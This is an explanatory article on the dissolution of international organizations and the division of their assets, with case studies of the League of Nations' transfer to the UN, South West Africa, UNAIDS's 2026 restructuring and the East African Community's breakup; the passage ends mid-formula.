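# How international organizations are dissolved and their assets divided, from the League of Nations to an AI consortium

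## How an international organization ends and who owns what is left

An international organization is a body that states create by agreement, with its own staff, budget and legal standing. The United Nations is the best known, but most are much smaller and do a single job, such as coordinating radio frequencies or running a shared laboratory. Such an organization can own a headquarters, hold bank accounts, employ people and run up debts in its own name, much as a company can. But no official can strike it off a register and no bankruptcy court can sell its assets, so members who want to close it have to settle among themselves who gets the building, who pays the pensions and where the archive goes.

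Dissolution is the act or event that ends the organization's legal existence. In liquidation, someone lists its assets, pays its debts and distributes the rest, which lawyers call the surplus. A successor is a body that takes over some or all of the organization's work, but it has no automatic right to the property.

More than two hundred international organizations have ended since 1815. Some proposals for governing advanced AI would add a new kind, a consortium in which several states jointly develop the most capable systems. Its most valuable asset would probably be its model weights, the numbers produced by training that make up an AI model. Unlike a headquarters building, weights can be copied, so two parties can each hold a complete set. No such consortium exists yet, so any account of how one might close has to start from older organizations and the law that developed around them.

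### How often organizations end

Between 1815 and 2005, states founded 561 intergovernmental organizations with at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. By 2015, 218 of them (39%) had ceased to exist, after an average of 23 years. Of those 218, 47 (22%) ended within ten years of their founding, and about half within twenty.

The 23-year average covers only organizations that have already died, so it is not a life expectancy. It is also skewed toward short lives, because an organization founded in 1995 could be included only if it died by age twenty. Of the 24 organizations in the count that were founded before 1900, eleven were still operating in 2015. Even so, the death rate is higher than most theories of international relations would suggest. Scholars have generally expected these organizations to last, reasoning that keeping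 an old one is easier than negotiating a new one, and that staff who have finished their task will look for another.

International organizations have tended to end around the two world wars and decolonization. Those with worldwide membership outlast regional ones, and those with a broad remit outlast those with a narrow one. Security organizations end at a higher rate than average, while technical and scientific ones are significantly less likely to end than other types. Security bodies tend to collapse during political upheavals, and states tend not to replace them. Technical bodies often close in peacetime, when members want a reorganization that the old charter does not allow, and a new body with a similar job frequently follows. That successor is an obvious candidate to receive the laboratory or library. When a security body collapses without a successor, there may be nobody to take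 the assets except the members, who may by then be on bad terms.

### Five ways of ending

An international organization ends most simply when its founding treaty sets a term and the members let it run out, as the members of the European Coal and Steel Community did in 2002, after fifty years. The members don't have to vote to end it, but someone still has to deal with its money.

More often, the members decide to dissolve the organization. *International Organizations or Institutions, Succession* (Schmalenbach 2017), an entry in the Max Planck Encyclopedia of Public International Law, says they can do so by a unanimous decision of the organization's own organs or by the consent of its member states. A charter can set a different procedure. If it sets no procedure, the general law of treaties requires the consent of every party.

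Collecting formal approval from every government is slow, so in practice governments have sometimes treated the absence of any formal objection as enough. They closed the Office International d'Hygiène Publique, an early public health body, and the International Commission for Air Navigation in this way. The Assembly of the League of Nations had no power to dissolve the League, but it voted to do so and no member disputed the result. Schmalenbach reads several votes of this kind, including the 1947 vote that ended the United Nations Relief and Rehabilitation Administration (UNRRA), the relief agency of the Second World War, as declarations of what the member states wanted. On that reading, the legal force comes from the members rather than the assembly, so a single government that objected openly could have caused serious trouble.

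In a replacement, a new organization takes over the old one's task. The African Union replaced the Organization of African Unity in 2002. The Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) replaced the International Institute of Agriculture in 1946. Because the two had different members, every member of the Institute ratified a special protocol, and the FAO's members had to agree as well. A declaration by the Institute alone would not have bound anyone else. The old organization's work can also be split among several successors. UNRRA's functions went to four organizations, covering refugees, health, food and children.

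A merger ends at least two organizations and creates a new one. The convention that set up the European Space Agency, for example, gave the agency all the rights and obligations of two older bodies, one for space research and one for launchers. Both ceased to exist on the day the convention entered into force, so there was no gap in which their assets or debts belonged to no one. In a variant of the merger, an existing organization absorbs another and keeps its own identity. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, absorbed the International Bureau of Education, and the two signed an agreement in 1968 that covered the Bureau's assets as well as its functions.

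The last way an international organization can end is through disuse. Its members stop meeting and contributing, but no one passes a resolution to dissolve it. This is the worst ending for anyone with a claim on the property, because there is no liquidator and perhaps no official with authority to sign for a bank account.

An international organization can transfer functions or change its name without ceasing to exist. The Western European Union, a defence organization, gave its social and cultural work to the Council of Europe in 1960 and decided in 2000 to pass its crisis management to the European Union, but it continued to exist until 30 June 2011. When the Organization for European Economic Co-operation became the OECD, the new convention provided that its legal identity continued, so its property did not change owners.

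### Why a successor does not inherit

The end of an international organization can be compared to state succession, in which one state replaces another, but the law of state succession is based on territory. A state that takes over a piece of land normally gets the public buildings on it. When Czechoslovakia split in 1993, the federal buildings on Czech soil generally went to the Czech Republic and those on Slovak soil to Slovakia. The rules are meant to prevent a legal vacuum when sovereignty changes.

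Because an international organization has tasks but no territory, Schmalenbach defines succession between organizations as a transfer of functions, in which the old body loses a task and a legally distinct body takes it on. The two bodies need not have the same members, and no property has to move. The successor acquires the powers it needs to do the task. Buildings, equipment and money often move too, and their transfer is good evidence of succession, but the parties transfer them because it is convenient. The successor has "no legal title to the transfer of assets unless this has been separately agreed".

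The same separation applies to everything else the old organization leaves behind. Its employment contracts end when it does, and the successor decides whether to rehire anyone and on what terms. Debts stay with the old organization unless the successor agrees to take them on. In *Wencak v United Nations*, a creditor of UNRRA sued the UN, which had taken over UNRRA's assets and was running its liquidation. The New York court held in 1956 that the UN was acting as a trustee, paying from UNRRA's assets, and had not become liable for its debts.

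The one known exception to the need for consent concerns a function, not property. South Africa administered South West Africa, now Namibia, under League supervision, and refused to place the territory under the UN's trusteeship after the League closed. The International Court of Justice advised that the supervisory role had passed to the UN by operation of law. As Schmalenbach reconstructs the reasoning, such a transfer requires that the dissolved body performed an essential function within a regime that binds states generally, and that a similar organization is willing to take it over. She regards the case as unique, thinks hostility to the South African regime influenced the Court, and declines to infer a general rule from it.

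States negotiate the rest. The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts codifications of international law, listed succession between organizations as a possible topic in 1996 but had not added it to its long-term programme two decades later. Nearly every closure has had its own detailed agreement, which has left little general law to codify.

### Sharing the surplus

If no agreement sends the property elsewhere, it belongs to the members. Schmalenbach states the contribution rule: on liquidation every member has a right to a share of the assets, after debts, in proportion to its total contributions. Write $c_i$ for everything that member $i$ has paid in, $C$ for the payments of all members together, $A$ for the value of the assets and $D$ for the debts. The share is then

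$$s_i = \frac{c_i}{C}\,(A - D).$$

Suppose three members have paid in 60, 30 and 10 million dollars, and the organization owns 50 million and owes 20 million. The surplus is 30 million, and the members receive 18, 9 and 3 million.

This rule has less support than its confident wording suggests. The only case cited is the League, where members outside the UN received their shares in cash and UN members received a credit in the UN's books. The rule also leaves open how to compare a payment made in 1960 with one made in 2020, and how to price a site or a machine that a member supplied instead of money. A state that paid for thirty years and withdrew shortly before the dissolution seems to get nothing, since the right belongs to the members of the dissolved organization.

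The formula also divides only the value of the assets. A building can't be split like cash, so the members must either sell it or let one of them keep it and compensate the others. If the debts exceed the assets, the formula gives a negative number, but it doesn't settle whether the members must pay the shortfall. That question came before the English courts in the 1980s, after the International Tin Council collapsed.

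### Immunity and the host state

An international organization's ability to own property depends on its legal personality, which is its capacity to hold rights and duties separately from its members. The 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations, which follows the usual pattern, gives the UN the capacity to make contracts, buy and sell property, and bring legal proceedings. Under the convention, national courts have no jurisdiction over the UN or its property unless the UN waives its immunity, and no government may search, requisition or confiscate that property, wherever it is.

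Immunity exists so that no single government can pressure an organization that belongs to many. When the organization closes, its creditors usually have to rely on whatever procedure it offers, whereas a creditor of an ordinary company can ask a court to seize the company's assets. In principle, immunity ends with the organization, so local courts could then have power over a lorry or a server that had been protected from them. Members can avoid this by keeping the organization in legal existence solely for liquidation, until every asset has an owner.

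The host state, where the offices or equipment stand, has the most practical influence in that period. A headquarters agreement normally bars the host's police from entering without permission, but the host still controls the roads, the power supply and the customs post. It may also have provided the land on conditions, in which case the organization has less to divide than appears in its accounts.

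A successor that hopes to move into the same building cannot simply rely on the old agreement. Schmalenbach notes that treaty rights generally do not pass automatically from one organization to another, even when they relate to a function that has been transferred. When the Coal and Steel Community ended, the European Community adopted a formal decision to take its place in its international agreements and notified the other parties, who could have objected but did not. The lawyers thought this step necessary even though the two bodies had the same member states and shared institutions, which made the succession about as easy as one can be.

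### UNAIDS and the closure its board refused

The UN has spent the past year arguing over whether to close the Joint United Nations Programme on HIV/AIDS (UNAIDS), which coordinates the AIDS work of eleven "cosponsors", among them the World Health Organization, UNICEF and the World Bank. UNAIDS is not an international organization in the strict sense, because the UN's Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC) created it. The count of 561 excludes bodies that other organizations set up. In September 2025 the UN Secretary-General proposed to "sunset" UNAIDS by the end of 2026 and move its expertise into other parts of the UN system during 2027. The proposal was part of UN80, a programme of reforms and savings that he had put forward that March.

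He could only propose this. UNAIDS pointed out at once, in *Delivering to end AIDS by 2030 and sustain the HIV response beyond* (2025), that member states and governing bodies would determine how the reforms went ahead. On 27 April 2026 the UN (2026) still gave closure as its objective and described the process. A working group would report to the UNAIDS board, the board's conclusions would go to ECOSOC for decision in November, and the specialized agencies among the cosponsors would decide separately about their own participation.

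On 26 October 2026 the UNAIDS board rejected closure and chose to turn the organization into a smaller "hub" (Cullinan, 2026, *UNAIDS Board Rejects ‘Sunsetting’, Opting Instead For Transformation*). The decision was unanimous, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026), and the change will be phased according to each country's readiness. The board's chair is to report the outcome to ECOSOC. In November, southern African health ministers warned that disruptive reform could jeopardize the goal of ending AIDS by 2030 (UNAIDS, 2026).

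Under the plan, the hub keeps four functions: leadership and advocacy, coordination, data and accountability, and support for communities. The working group wants the cosponsors to do the technical work. Six of them, including the World Health Organization and UNICEF, have been "lead" cosponsors since December 2025, and the other five are "affiliates". Country-level work is to move into national institutions over time.

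UNAIDS made most of its staff cuts before the decision. Cullinan reports that staff numbers fell from 608 to 294, with only 19 people left at the large Geneva headquarters. DevelopmentAid's *UNAIDS’ future in doubt as UN and agency diverge on closure plans* gives a starting figure of 661, which fits better with the 55% cut that the executive director, Winnie Byanyima, described to the board. UNAIDS was also due to reduce the number of countries where it has a presence from 84 to 54.

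Plans for assigning the money and property are much less advanced. The secretariat's 2026 budget is $85.1 million, of which 55% goes on staff. DevelopmentAid describes the agency as almost entirely dependent on voluntary contributions, so the contribution rule, which assumes that members have shares, fits it badly. In UNAIDS's *Terms of Reference* (2026), the board told the working group to propose how to transfer, dispose of or consolidate assets, and how to finance pensions, separation payments, health insurance for retired staff and pending legal cases. The group was also to work out whether each obligation should stay with the hub, pass to the hub's host, or follow a function to another agency. According to Schmalenbach, these assets and obligations do not move with the functions unless somebody agrees that they should.

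The board has told Byanyima to set up a task team to produce a fully costed implementation plan. Her term ends on 31 December 2026. The Secretary-General, whose proposal the board rejected, must appoint an interim head to manage the transition.

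## The League of Nations and its transfer to the United Nations

The only precedent for the contribution rule is the League of Nations, which states set up in 1920 to prevent another world war. By 1945 it owned a palace and a park in Geneva, a large library, an archive and some cash. It was also responsible for a pension fund, and its members owed it tens of millions of Swiss francs in contributions.

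The League kept working on a small scale through the Second World War. The Assembly, where each member had one vote, had prepared for a crisis by giving its administrative and financial powers to the Secretary-General and a small body called the Supervisory Commission (Mumby 2022). More than 80% of the staff left after Germany invaded western Europe in 1940. Those who stayed worked in Geneva, London, Princeton and Washington under Seán Lester, an Irish official.

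By 1943 the Allies clearly wanted a new organization rather than a revived League. They signed the UN Charter in the summer of 1945, and Lester's staff then turned to liquidating the League. Because of the wartime arrangement, the League already had people who could negotiate over its property without first calling all the members together.

### The common plan

On 18 December 1945 the UN's Preparatory Commission appointed a committee of eight countries to agree terms for the transfer with the League's Supervisory Commission. Three of the eight were not League members. The United States had never joined, Chile had left, and the League had expelled the Soviet Union in 1939 for attacking Finland. The committee had instructions to seek terms that were "just and convenient", and it reported in under six weeks.

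The committee's chairman told the UN General Assembly that it had wanted a "clean sweep" that left nothing to cause trouble later, and a final financial settlement. Papers Past, New Zealand's archive of digitized documents, has an account of the debate. The UN General Assembly's *Common Plan for the Transfer of League of Nations Assets* (1946) provided for the UN to take all the League's material assets, from buildings to stationery, on or about 1 August 1946. The League would pay its own debts, collect its arrears, arrange for someone else to take over the pensions and share out any remaining cash. The UN would have no say in those matters and no responsibility for them.

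The price was the hardest point to settle. The committee had instructions to agree on a value that meant "neither profit nor loss" for the UN, but a conference palace in Geneva had no obvious market price, and nobody yet knew what the UN would use it for. The two sides settled on what the League had originally paid. According to the UN General Assembly's *Report of the Committee Set Up by the Preparatory Commission* (1946), they also considered postponing the valuation. The Supervisory Commission objected that it could not close the League until the sum was settled, and the committee worried that delay might draw the UN into financial dealings with non-member states.

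The assets transferred to the UN, including the League's headquarters, the Palais des Nations, and its fixtures and fittings, came to more than 46 million Swiss francs at cost price. This was probably a low price. New Zealand's delegates, in their report (archived on Papers Past), thought cost price "extremely favourable" to the UN because prices had risen so much since the League built and furnished the headquarters.

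The UN credited League members that had joined the UN with their shares, rather than paying the League in cash. The credits were in dollars, at the exchange rate on the day of transfer. The General Assembly would decide later what members could use them for, but it had to make them available by 31 December 1948. League members outside the UN, such as Switzerland and Ireland, had to seek their shares from the League.

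If some members use credits to pay less into the UN, the others have to pay more or the UN has to spend less. The United States had no share in the League and paid about two fifths of the UN's early budget, so it probably bore much of the cost of the credits.

### What the UN declined to take over

The UN General Assembly approved the plan on 12 February 1946 in resolution 24(I), *Transfer of Certain Functions, Activities and Assets of the League of Nations*. Most of the resolution concerns the League's functions, and the Assembly reserved the right to refuse any of them.

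The General Assembly readily agreed to take custody of signed treaties and handle the clerical work of recording ratifications and sending out copies. It was willing in principle to take on the League's technical work, and asked the Economic and Social Council to decide which UN body should do what and, in the meantime, to keep the League's economic research, epidemic reporting and opium control running. The Assembly was much more guarded about political functions, promising only that a UN organ would examine any request from the parties to a treaty for the UN to take over a political role from the League.

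The UN also refused to administer the League's staff pension fund or the pensions of the judges of the Permanent Court of International Justice, the League-era world court. The League's final Assembly therefore assigned both to the International Labour Organization (ILO), which sets labour standards and had been a largely self-governing part of the League system. The choice made sense because the ILO's staff already had a large stake in the staff fund, but the ILO's governing body still had to agree.

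The ILO did well in the liquidation. It received its own Geneva building, which the League separated from the property going to the UN, and kept the right to use the Palais's Assembly Hall and library. It proposed paying a share of the hall's upkeep based on how much of the year it used the hall, and giving three months' notice of its conferences.

Most League officials in the departments that moved became UN officials. They worked on the UN's terms, but often at the same desks. *Dungy on Mumby, 'Dismantling the League of Nations'* (2025), a review of Mumby's later book, mentions a secretary who had twenty minutes to decide on a new post.

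The UN was selective about what it took over from the League partly for political reasons, since some of its founders did not want it to look like a revived League. UN Geneva's *The founding of the United Nations* still describes the UN as officially having "no connection" with the League, although UN Geneva's headquarters, the Palais des Nations, was built for the League.

### The final Assembly and the Board of Liquidation

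Delegates from 35 governments met in Geneva from 8 to 18 April 1946. The League temporarily expanded its staff to 397 to handle the meeting. British officials had drafted resolutions on all the major items in advance, and the New Zealand delegation thought these drafts were a large part of the reason the proceedings moved quickly.

The League's power to dissolve the Permanent Court was doubtful because some parties to the treaty that governed the Court were not League members. Delegates discussed this outside the meeting hall and then dissolved the Court anyway. Its replacement, the International Court of Justice, was already operating, and according to the New Zealanders the delegates wanted "to make a tidy job of the liquidation". The argument might have gone differently if one of the non-member parties had wanted to keep the old Court.

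To dissolve the League, the Assembly relied on an article of the Covenant, the League's founding treaty, that let it deal with any matter within the League's sphere of action. Under the *Text of Assembly Resolution for the Dissolution of the League of Nations*, also on Papers Past, the League ceased to exist the day after the session closed, "except for the sole purpose of the liquidation of its affairs".

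The Assembly put a nine-member Board of Liquidation in charge and gave it full power to make agreements in the League's name. The Board could fill its own vacancies, or leave them open as long as at least five members remained. The Secretary-General answered to the Board, which had to report to the member states every three months. The League's auditor stayed in office until he had audited the final accounts. Ordinary Board members received 2,000 Swiss francs a month.

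Carl Hambro, a Norwegian, chaired the Board. He had also chaired the Supervisory Commission and led the League's side in negotiating the common plan, which he now had to carry out. The Board met 42 times between April 1946 and July 1947, and most of its decisions were about money.

### Handing over the property

Lester and the UN's representative in Geneva, Wlodzimierz Moderow, carried out the main transfer on 1 August 1946, the date the planners had suggested in January. The detailed agreement, in the UN General Assembly's *Transfer of the Assets of the League of Nations* (1946), shows that much of a headquarters consists of rights other than ownership. The League owned about 20 hectares of land outright, with four villas. For the Ariana site, it could pass on only the "transferable rights" it held under a 1929 agreement with Switzerland. The UN also took over several small obligations,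 including limits on building on one plot and duties concerning underground mains. The land registry recorded the change the same day.

Lester and Moderow transferred ownership while UN staff were still checking the inventory, and left the final valuation to a later protocol. Because the League no longer owned its offices, the agreement also let its remaining staff use the rooms, furniture and supplies free of charge until they finished the liquidation.

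Governments and private donors had given the League many works of art, some of them very valuable. The UN took these without payment and on the donors' original terms, including any conditions they had attached, so nobody had to price them. The New Zealand delegation hoped the gifts would stay in the building the donors had intended them for.

The archives of the League and the Permanent Court also went to the UN. The League offered to send current files as soon as the UN wanted them, and the planners recommended keeping the archives where they would be most useful to the UN's work. The League's archives are still in Geneva, and *The Wartime Experience of the League of Nations, 1939-47* (Edwards, 2013) draws on them. The UN also agreed to finish the League's published series of treaties.

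The Court's former rooms in The Hague were a separate problem because they were in the Peace Palace, which belonged to the Carnegie Foundation. The League had altered the rooms with the help of two loans from the foundation, and several instalments were still due. The General Assembly sent a small committee to help negotiate the new court's use of the building.

### Dividing the money

According to the New Zealand delegation's report, the final Assembly decided that only current members could share in the assets and that each member's percentage would be based on everything it had paid since the League began. The same percentages applied to the buildings and the cash. A member with a 1% share would have had a claim to about 460,000 francs for the buildings alone. The delegates could not yet say how much New Zealand would get, because contributions were still coming in and each payment changed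 the percentages.

Unpaid contributions were the largest complication. At the end of 1945, members owed about 6.25 million francs for that year and more than 26 million for earlier years, together about 70% of the value later put on the Palais and the other fixed assets. The League had already written off more than 25 million. A special committee negotiated with each debtor separately, considering what each could afford, and in some cases accepted an agreed sum if the debtor paid at once.

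For those who still did not pay, the League deducted the debt from the member's share and put the money back into the pot for division by the same percentages. Let $M$ be the sum to be divided, $p_i$ a member's percentage, $a_i$ its arrears and $a$ the arrears deducted from all members together. If debtors take part in the second division too, as the delegation's wording suggests, the member receives

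$$r_i = p_i\,(M + a) - a_i.$$

Suppose the pot is 50 million francs and the only debtor has a 10% share and owes 2 million. Deducting the debt reduces its share from 5 million to 3 million, and it gets back a tenth of the 2 million deducted, for a total of 3.2 million. If it had paid the 2 million first and then taken 10% of a 52 million pot, it would also have netted 3.2 million. But paying would have raised its percentage too, so it would have ended up slightly better off. Some debtors wanted to settle before the dissolution to share on equal terms.

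Deducting arrears from a member's share can't recover more than the share is worth. *Board of Liquidation* (1947), in the journal *International Organization*, reports that arrears fell from 29.5 million francs at the end of August 1946 to 11.1 million at the end of April 1947. The 21 states still in arrears then owed an average of about 530,000 francs each, more than the value of a 1% share of the buildings. This result looks better than the New Zealanders had expected, since they thought the League would lose a large proportion of the arrears, but some of the fall may reflect debts that the Board reduced or cancelled.

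The Assembly wanted the League to distribute its spare cash as soon as the calculations were done. It left the Board to agree with each member outside the UN on how to handle that member's share of the buildings, and those members eventually received cash. Presumably this cash came from the League's own funds, since the UN had paid the League nothing, and UN members took more of the credits in exchange.

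The rule that only current members could share in the assets immediately caused an argument. One proposal at the final Assembly would have given the Soviet Union a share for its role in the war. The delegates found this impracticable "on technical grounds" and instead passed a tribute to the Soviet contribution to victory. Later in 1946, the Soviet Union, Brazil and Chile raised the matter again at the UN, where they had votes. The General Assembly's budget committee suggested that the states with credits consult about giving comparable shares to former League members that had since joined the UN.

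They seem to have agreed. The General Assembly dealt with the credits in resolution 250(III) on 11 December 1948, twenty days before the deadline. The record of the UN General Assembly's *Transfer of the assets of the League of Nations* (1948) lists an annex with the adjustments needed to credit "nine additional participants". So the League's rule that only current members could share was not followed in practice, at least for former members that belonged to the UN. Germany, Italy and Japan had also paid into the League for years before leaving it, but they were not UN members in 1948 and could not have received credits in its books.

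The League divided its assets by past contributions, but it is a weaker precedent for the contribution rule because former members with enough political influence reopened the question of who counted as a member, and because the states with credits could concede when the sums were so small.

### The last officials and the tax case

By the start of 1947 the League had only twenty employees. They still had to close or transfer small funds, set up a League museum in the Palais and answer the Board's questions about outstanding debts. Dungy writes that the Board "grew fixated" on recovering even small sums, and that the staff found the resulting work tedious and thankless. The Board was less careful with money when the League's reputation was at stake, and paid for a much grander museum than it had first planned.

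The Board held its last meeting on 23 July 1947 and dissolved itself. It closed its accounts as of 31 July, according to *Liquidation of League of Nations Functions* (1948), an article in the *American Journal of International Law*. Lester went home to Ireland in August. Three officials under Valentin Stencek stayed to issue the Board's final report, see the accounts through the audit and pay out the remaining cash. They finished on 25 October 1947, eighteen months after the League officially closed.

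The only unfinished business was a tax dispute with the United States Treasury. The Board could not wait for the outcome, so it appointed Percy Watterson, a former League treasury official then working in Washington for the Food and Agriculture Organization, as trustee and liquidating agent. The case produced no result, and Watterson sent the League's last official message to its members in January 1948. Neither he nor the former colleague in Geneva to whom he reported the outcome was paid.

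### Why the liquidation was orderly

The League's property passed to new owners within about six months of the common plan. Governments argued about their shares but did not fight over the buildings.

The overlap in membership probably helped the transfer most. The great majority of League members had already joined the UN, so for them the sale moved property between two organizations they belonged to. A low price for the Palais cost them little because they would be among its new owners. The disputes came from states that belonged to only one of the two.

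The UN was also already operating, and it wanted the Palais. No one else seemed likely to buy an enormous office building with an assembly hall, on a site where the League held only limited rights. Without competing buyers or a market price, the two sides had good reason to choose a simple formula. Valuing the building at cost would have been much harder if several members had wanted it for themselves.

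The League had few debts. It owed compensation to its departing staff and some loan instalments to the Carnegie Foundation, while its members owed it more than 30 million francs. Nobody had to decide whether the members were liable for the League's debts, and creditors had no reason to try to sue before the others did.

Preparation also helped keep the transfer orderly. Negotiators had settled the price and the method of payment before the League voted to close, and the Assembly then gave a small board enough authority to finish the job. Dungy, following Mumby, still calls the episode a "chaotic succession", and for the staff it often was. It also helped the liquidators that governments were willing to overlook legal doubts, such as those over the dissolution of the Permanent Court. The handover of the League's supervision of colonial territories went less well, because one of the governments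 involved had a strong reason to exploit the legal doubt.

### South West Africa, a function nobody had assigned

After the First World War, the League gave states mandates to administer former German and Ottoman territories. The administering state had to promote the welfare of the inhabitants and report to the League every year. South Africa held the mandate for South West Africa, now Namibia.

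The UN Charter created trusteeship, an arrangement similar to the League's mandates, but a territory entered it only through a new agreement with the administering state. Resolution 24(I) did not provide for mandates without such an agreement, since the General Assembly had offered to examine political functions only on request. At the League's final Assembly, the states with mandates announced that they would keep administering their territories under the old principles until they had made other arrangements with the UN. The Chinese delegate proposed a resolution that noted these promises and acknowledged that the League's functions would end. The League Assembly adopted it with minor changes and little discussion.

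Delegates disagreed about the status of the League's mandates. Egypt's representative declared that the mandates had ended with the League and that Palestine should therefore not be placed under trusteeship, according to *League of Nations dies, willing its assets to U.N* (1946), a news report reposted by TimeGhost. Hambro replied that the UN would probably discuss the matter in September.

In December 1946 the General Assembly refused South Africa's request to annex South West Africa, and South Africa then declined to negotiate a trusteeship agreement. In 1949 it stopped sending reports, arguing that it had owed them to the League, which no longer existed. The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion, which the Court gave on 11 July 1950.

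The judges agreed unanimously that the territory was still under a mandate and that South Africa could not change its status alone. They also advised, by twelve votes to two, that South Africa must continue to send reports and the inhabitants' petitions, and that the UN should supervise it. The majority reasoned that the inhabitants needed supervision as much as before, and that the Charter preserved the rights they already had. It also read the League's 1946 resolution as assuming that the UN would take over. The UN's supervision was not to go beyond the League's. The Court held, by eight votes to six, that South Africa had no duty to place the territory under trusteeship.

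The two dissenters on supervision, Arnold McNair and John Read, agreed that the mandate had survived, but not that the duty to report could pass to another organization without South Africa's consent. They had the better argument under the ordinary law of succession, and the resolution on which the majority relied did say that the League's functions would end. But because the League's members had failed to name a new supervisor, the dissenters' view would have let South Africa keep the territory without the supervision that had been a condition of receiving it.

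The advisory opinion was not binding, and South Africa rejected it. The General Assembly declared the mandate terminated in 1966, and in 1971 the Court advised that South Africa's presence in the territory was illegal. Namibia became independent in 1990, 44 years after the League's final Assembly.

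## The East African Community and division among members in dispute

Unlike the League, the East African Community had no successor to take over its property. Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda jointly owned railways, harbours and an airline. When they fell out in 1977, each country kept the assets in its own territory, and the three took another seven years to agree on what they owed one another for them.

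### What the three states owned

Under British rule the three territories shared a railway, a postal service and other public services, and they continued to share many of them after independence. A treaty of 6 June 1967 placed these shared services under a new organization, the East African Community, which also ran a common market. Four public corporations operated the railways, the harbours, the posts and telecommunications, and the airline. The Community also had a development bank, a flying school at Soroti in Uganda, and a group of smaller activities called the General Fund Services.

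The corporations were supposed to fund themselves from fares and charges rather than from annual member contributions, which had funded the League. Their property was spread very unevenly across the three countries, partly because Uganda is landlocked and had no seaports.

The Community collapsed after ten years, despite what Fossey-Warren, in *Economic and Political Causes of the Collapse of the East African Community*, describes as widespread public support and repeated promises of commitment from all three governments. Whang (2016), in *The Collapse of a Regional Institution*, dates the railways' decisive failure to 1974, when regional offices stopped sending the central headquarters enough money to keep the trains running. Managers had earlier moved powers to a regional headquarters in each country, hoping to strengthen the railway corporation, but Whang argues that this made it easier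 to break up.

### The quarrel over debts

The members were arguing about shares before the collapse because they had debts to pay. About half of the Community's long-term debt was owed to the World Bank. The three states had guaranteed the Bank's loans "jointly and severally", so the Bank could demand the full amount from any one of them.

Internal memos in the World Bank Group Archives' *East African Community* file show that payments had been arriving late since February 1973. Bank staff blamed the railway's insolvency (it had gone almost nine years without a fare increase), a shortage of foreign currency, and the lack of an agreed formula for sharing the burden. Whang thinks that the currency shortage alone can't explain the crisis of 1974 and that national rivalry mattered more. The memos partly support this view. After Idi Amin, Uganda's president, claimed Kenyan territory in early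 1976, Kenya and Tanzania refused to cover any part of Uganda's share, although their officials did not dispute the guarantee.

In the spring of 1976, Bank staff took a paper showing about five possible ratios to the three capitals. Ministers agreed to share the postal corporation's debts according to where its fixed assets were, but they could not agree on the railway. Kenya and Tanzania wanted equal thirds, while the Bank's staff proposed starting from the location of fixed assets, which would have cut Uganda's share from a third to 15%. The Bank suspended disbursements on its loans to Community institutions in April, and a month later the three governments accepted fixed contributions.

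Kenya preferred equal shares in discussions of the railway's debts. A few years later, according to World Bank Group Archives records, it was reluctant to cooperate with an inventory of assets because it had kept most of them.

### Each state keeps what it has

The Community broke up one corporation at a time, without a vote to dissolve it. Kenya launched its own airline early in 1977, and Tanzania closed its border with Kenya in February. The later settlement had to use different "division dates" for different bodies: 31 December 1976 for the posts, 15 February 1977 for the airline, and 30 June 1977 for the railways, the harbours and the General Fund Services.

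Most of the property could not be moved, so each government kept what was on its territory without sending in troops or bailiffs. Local staff went on running a harbour in Kenya, for example. But aircraft and railway wagons could have been in any of the three countries when the joint service ended, and whoever held them could refuse to send them back. Uganda was still waiting for coaches and wagons from Kenya in 1984.

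The treaty of 1967 remained formally in force after the break-up, until the three states abrogated it in 1984. The Parliament of Tanzania's *East African Community Mediation Agreement Act* (1987) transferred the old corporations' property to Tanzania's own harbour authority, railway, postal corporation and airline a decade after the break-up.

### Umbricht's inventory

The three governments did agree on a mediator in January 1978, the Swiss diplomat Victor Umbricht, according to the World Bank's *Announcement of East African Community Countries Name Mediator on January 13, 1978* (1978). He knew the World Bank well, having joined its staff in 1953. He could establish what there was to divide and propose how to share it, but he could not impose a division.

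In February 1980 Umbricht told Robert McNamara, the World Bank's president, that the antagonism among the governments was "huge" and that there had been no records from which to list the assets. Kenya had been reluctant to provide information, so he had collected it from outside sources, and he believed he now knew more than the governments realized. He still expected them to attack his findings, either because they wanted more or because they did not want to give anything back. His provisional view was that Kenya had too much, Uganda far too little and Tanzania slightly more than its due. He had also rejected Tanzania's claim for compensation for the "economic damage" caused by the break-up. Accepting it would have required an inquiry into who was to blame.

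After two interim reports in 1980, *The mediator East African Community consolidated Report of the Mediator* (Umbricht, 1981) presented Umbricht's final recommendations and alternative ways of dividing the assets and debts. Its factual appendices alone ran to more than 200 pages. Negotiations on his proposals lasted until 1984, and *Multilateral Mediation, Practical Experience and Lessons* (Umbricht, 1989) devotes a chapter to them.

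The figures he gathered became the basis of the agreement that the three presidents signed in Arusha on 14 May 1984. *The East African Community Mediation Agreement Bill, 2024* (The Uganda Gazette, 2024) contains its full text and annexes. The agreement defines "net assets" as everything a corporation owned on its division date, less any debts due within a year. It deals with long-term debts and pension funds separately. It converts all amounts to dollars at the rate of 30 June 1977, which was the same for each country's shilling, so no state could shrink its debt by letting its currency fall.

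On this basis the net assets came to $1,432.6 million. Kenya held 52% of them, Tanzania 35% and Uganda just under 13%.

### Choosing the percentages

The easiest rule would have been to divide the assets by location, with each state keeping those in its territory and owing the others nothing. Kenya would have gained the most from this. But the corporations had served all three states and borrowed on their joint guarantee, so Uganda could reasonably claim part of a Kenyan harbour.

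Equal shares, as might suit three equal partners in a firm, would have given each state $477.5 million. Kenya would have had to pay about $269 million and Tanzania $27 million.

The contribution rule was a poor fit because much of the railway was older than the three states, and the corporations had paid for their equipment out of charges and loans. There was also no list of members' contributions like the League's. The rule still played a small part in the settlement, which credited some governments for paying more than their share of the long-term debts between 1977 and 1984.

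The states settled on 42% for Kenya, 32% for Tanzania and 26% for Uganda. The agreement says these shares take account of both the location of the assets and the states' "common ownership interests", but does not show the calculation. The table compares the result with the two simpler rules, in millions of dollars.

| State | Assets held (location) | Equal thirds | Agreed share | Payment due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
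| Kenya | 746.4 | 477.5 | 601.7 | pays 144.7 |
| Tanzania | 504.8 | 477.5 | 458.4 | pays 46.4 |
| Uganda | 181.4 | 477.5 | 372.5 | receives 191.1 |

The agreed shares for Kenya and Uganda fall between what each would have received by location and by equal division, so they were probably a compromise. Tanzania's 32% is less than it would have received under either rule, so it can't be an average of the two. The negotiators must have weighed something else, or Tanzania must have given way.

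The payments follow from a short formula. Let $h_i$ be the value of the assets that state $i$ holds, $H$ the value of all the assets and $p_i$ the state's agreed percentage. Then it owes

$$t_i = h_i - p_i H,$$

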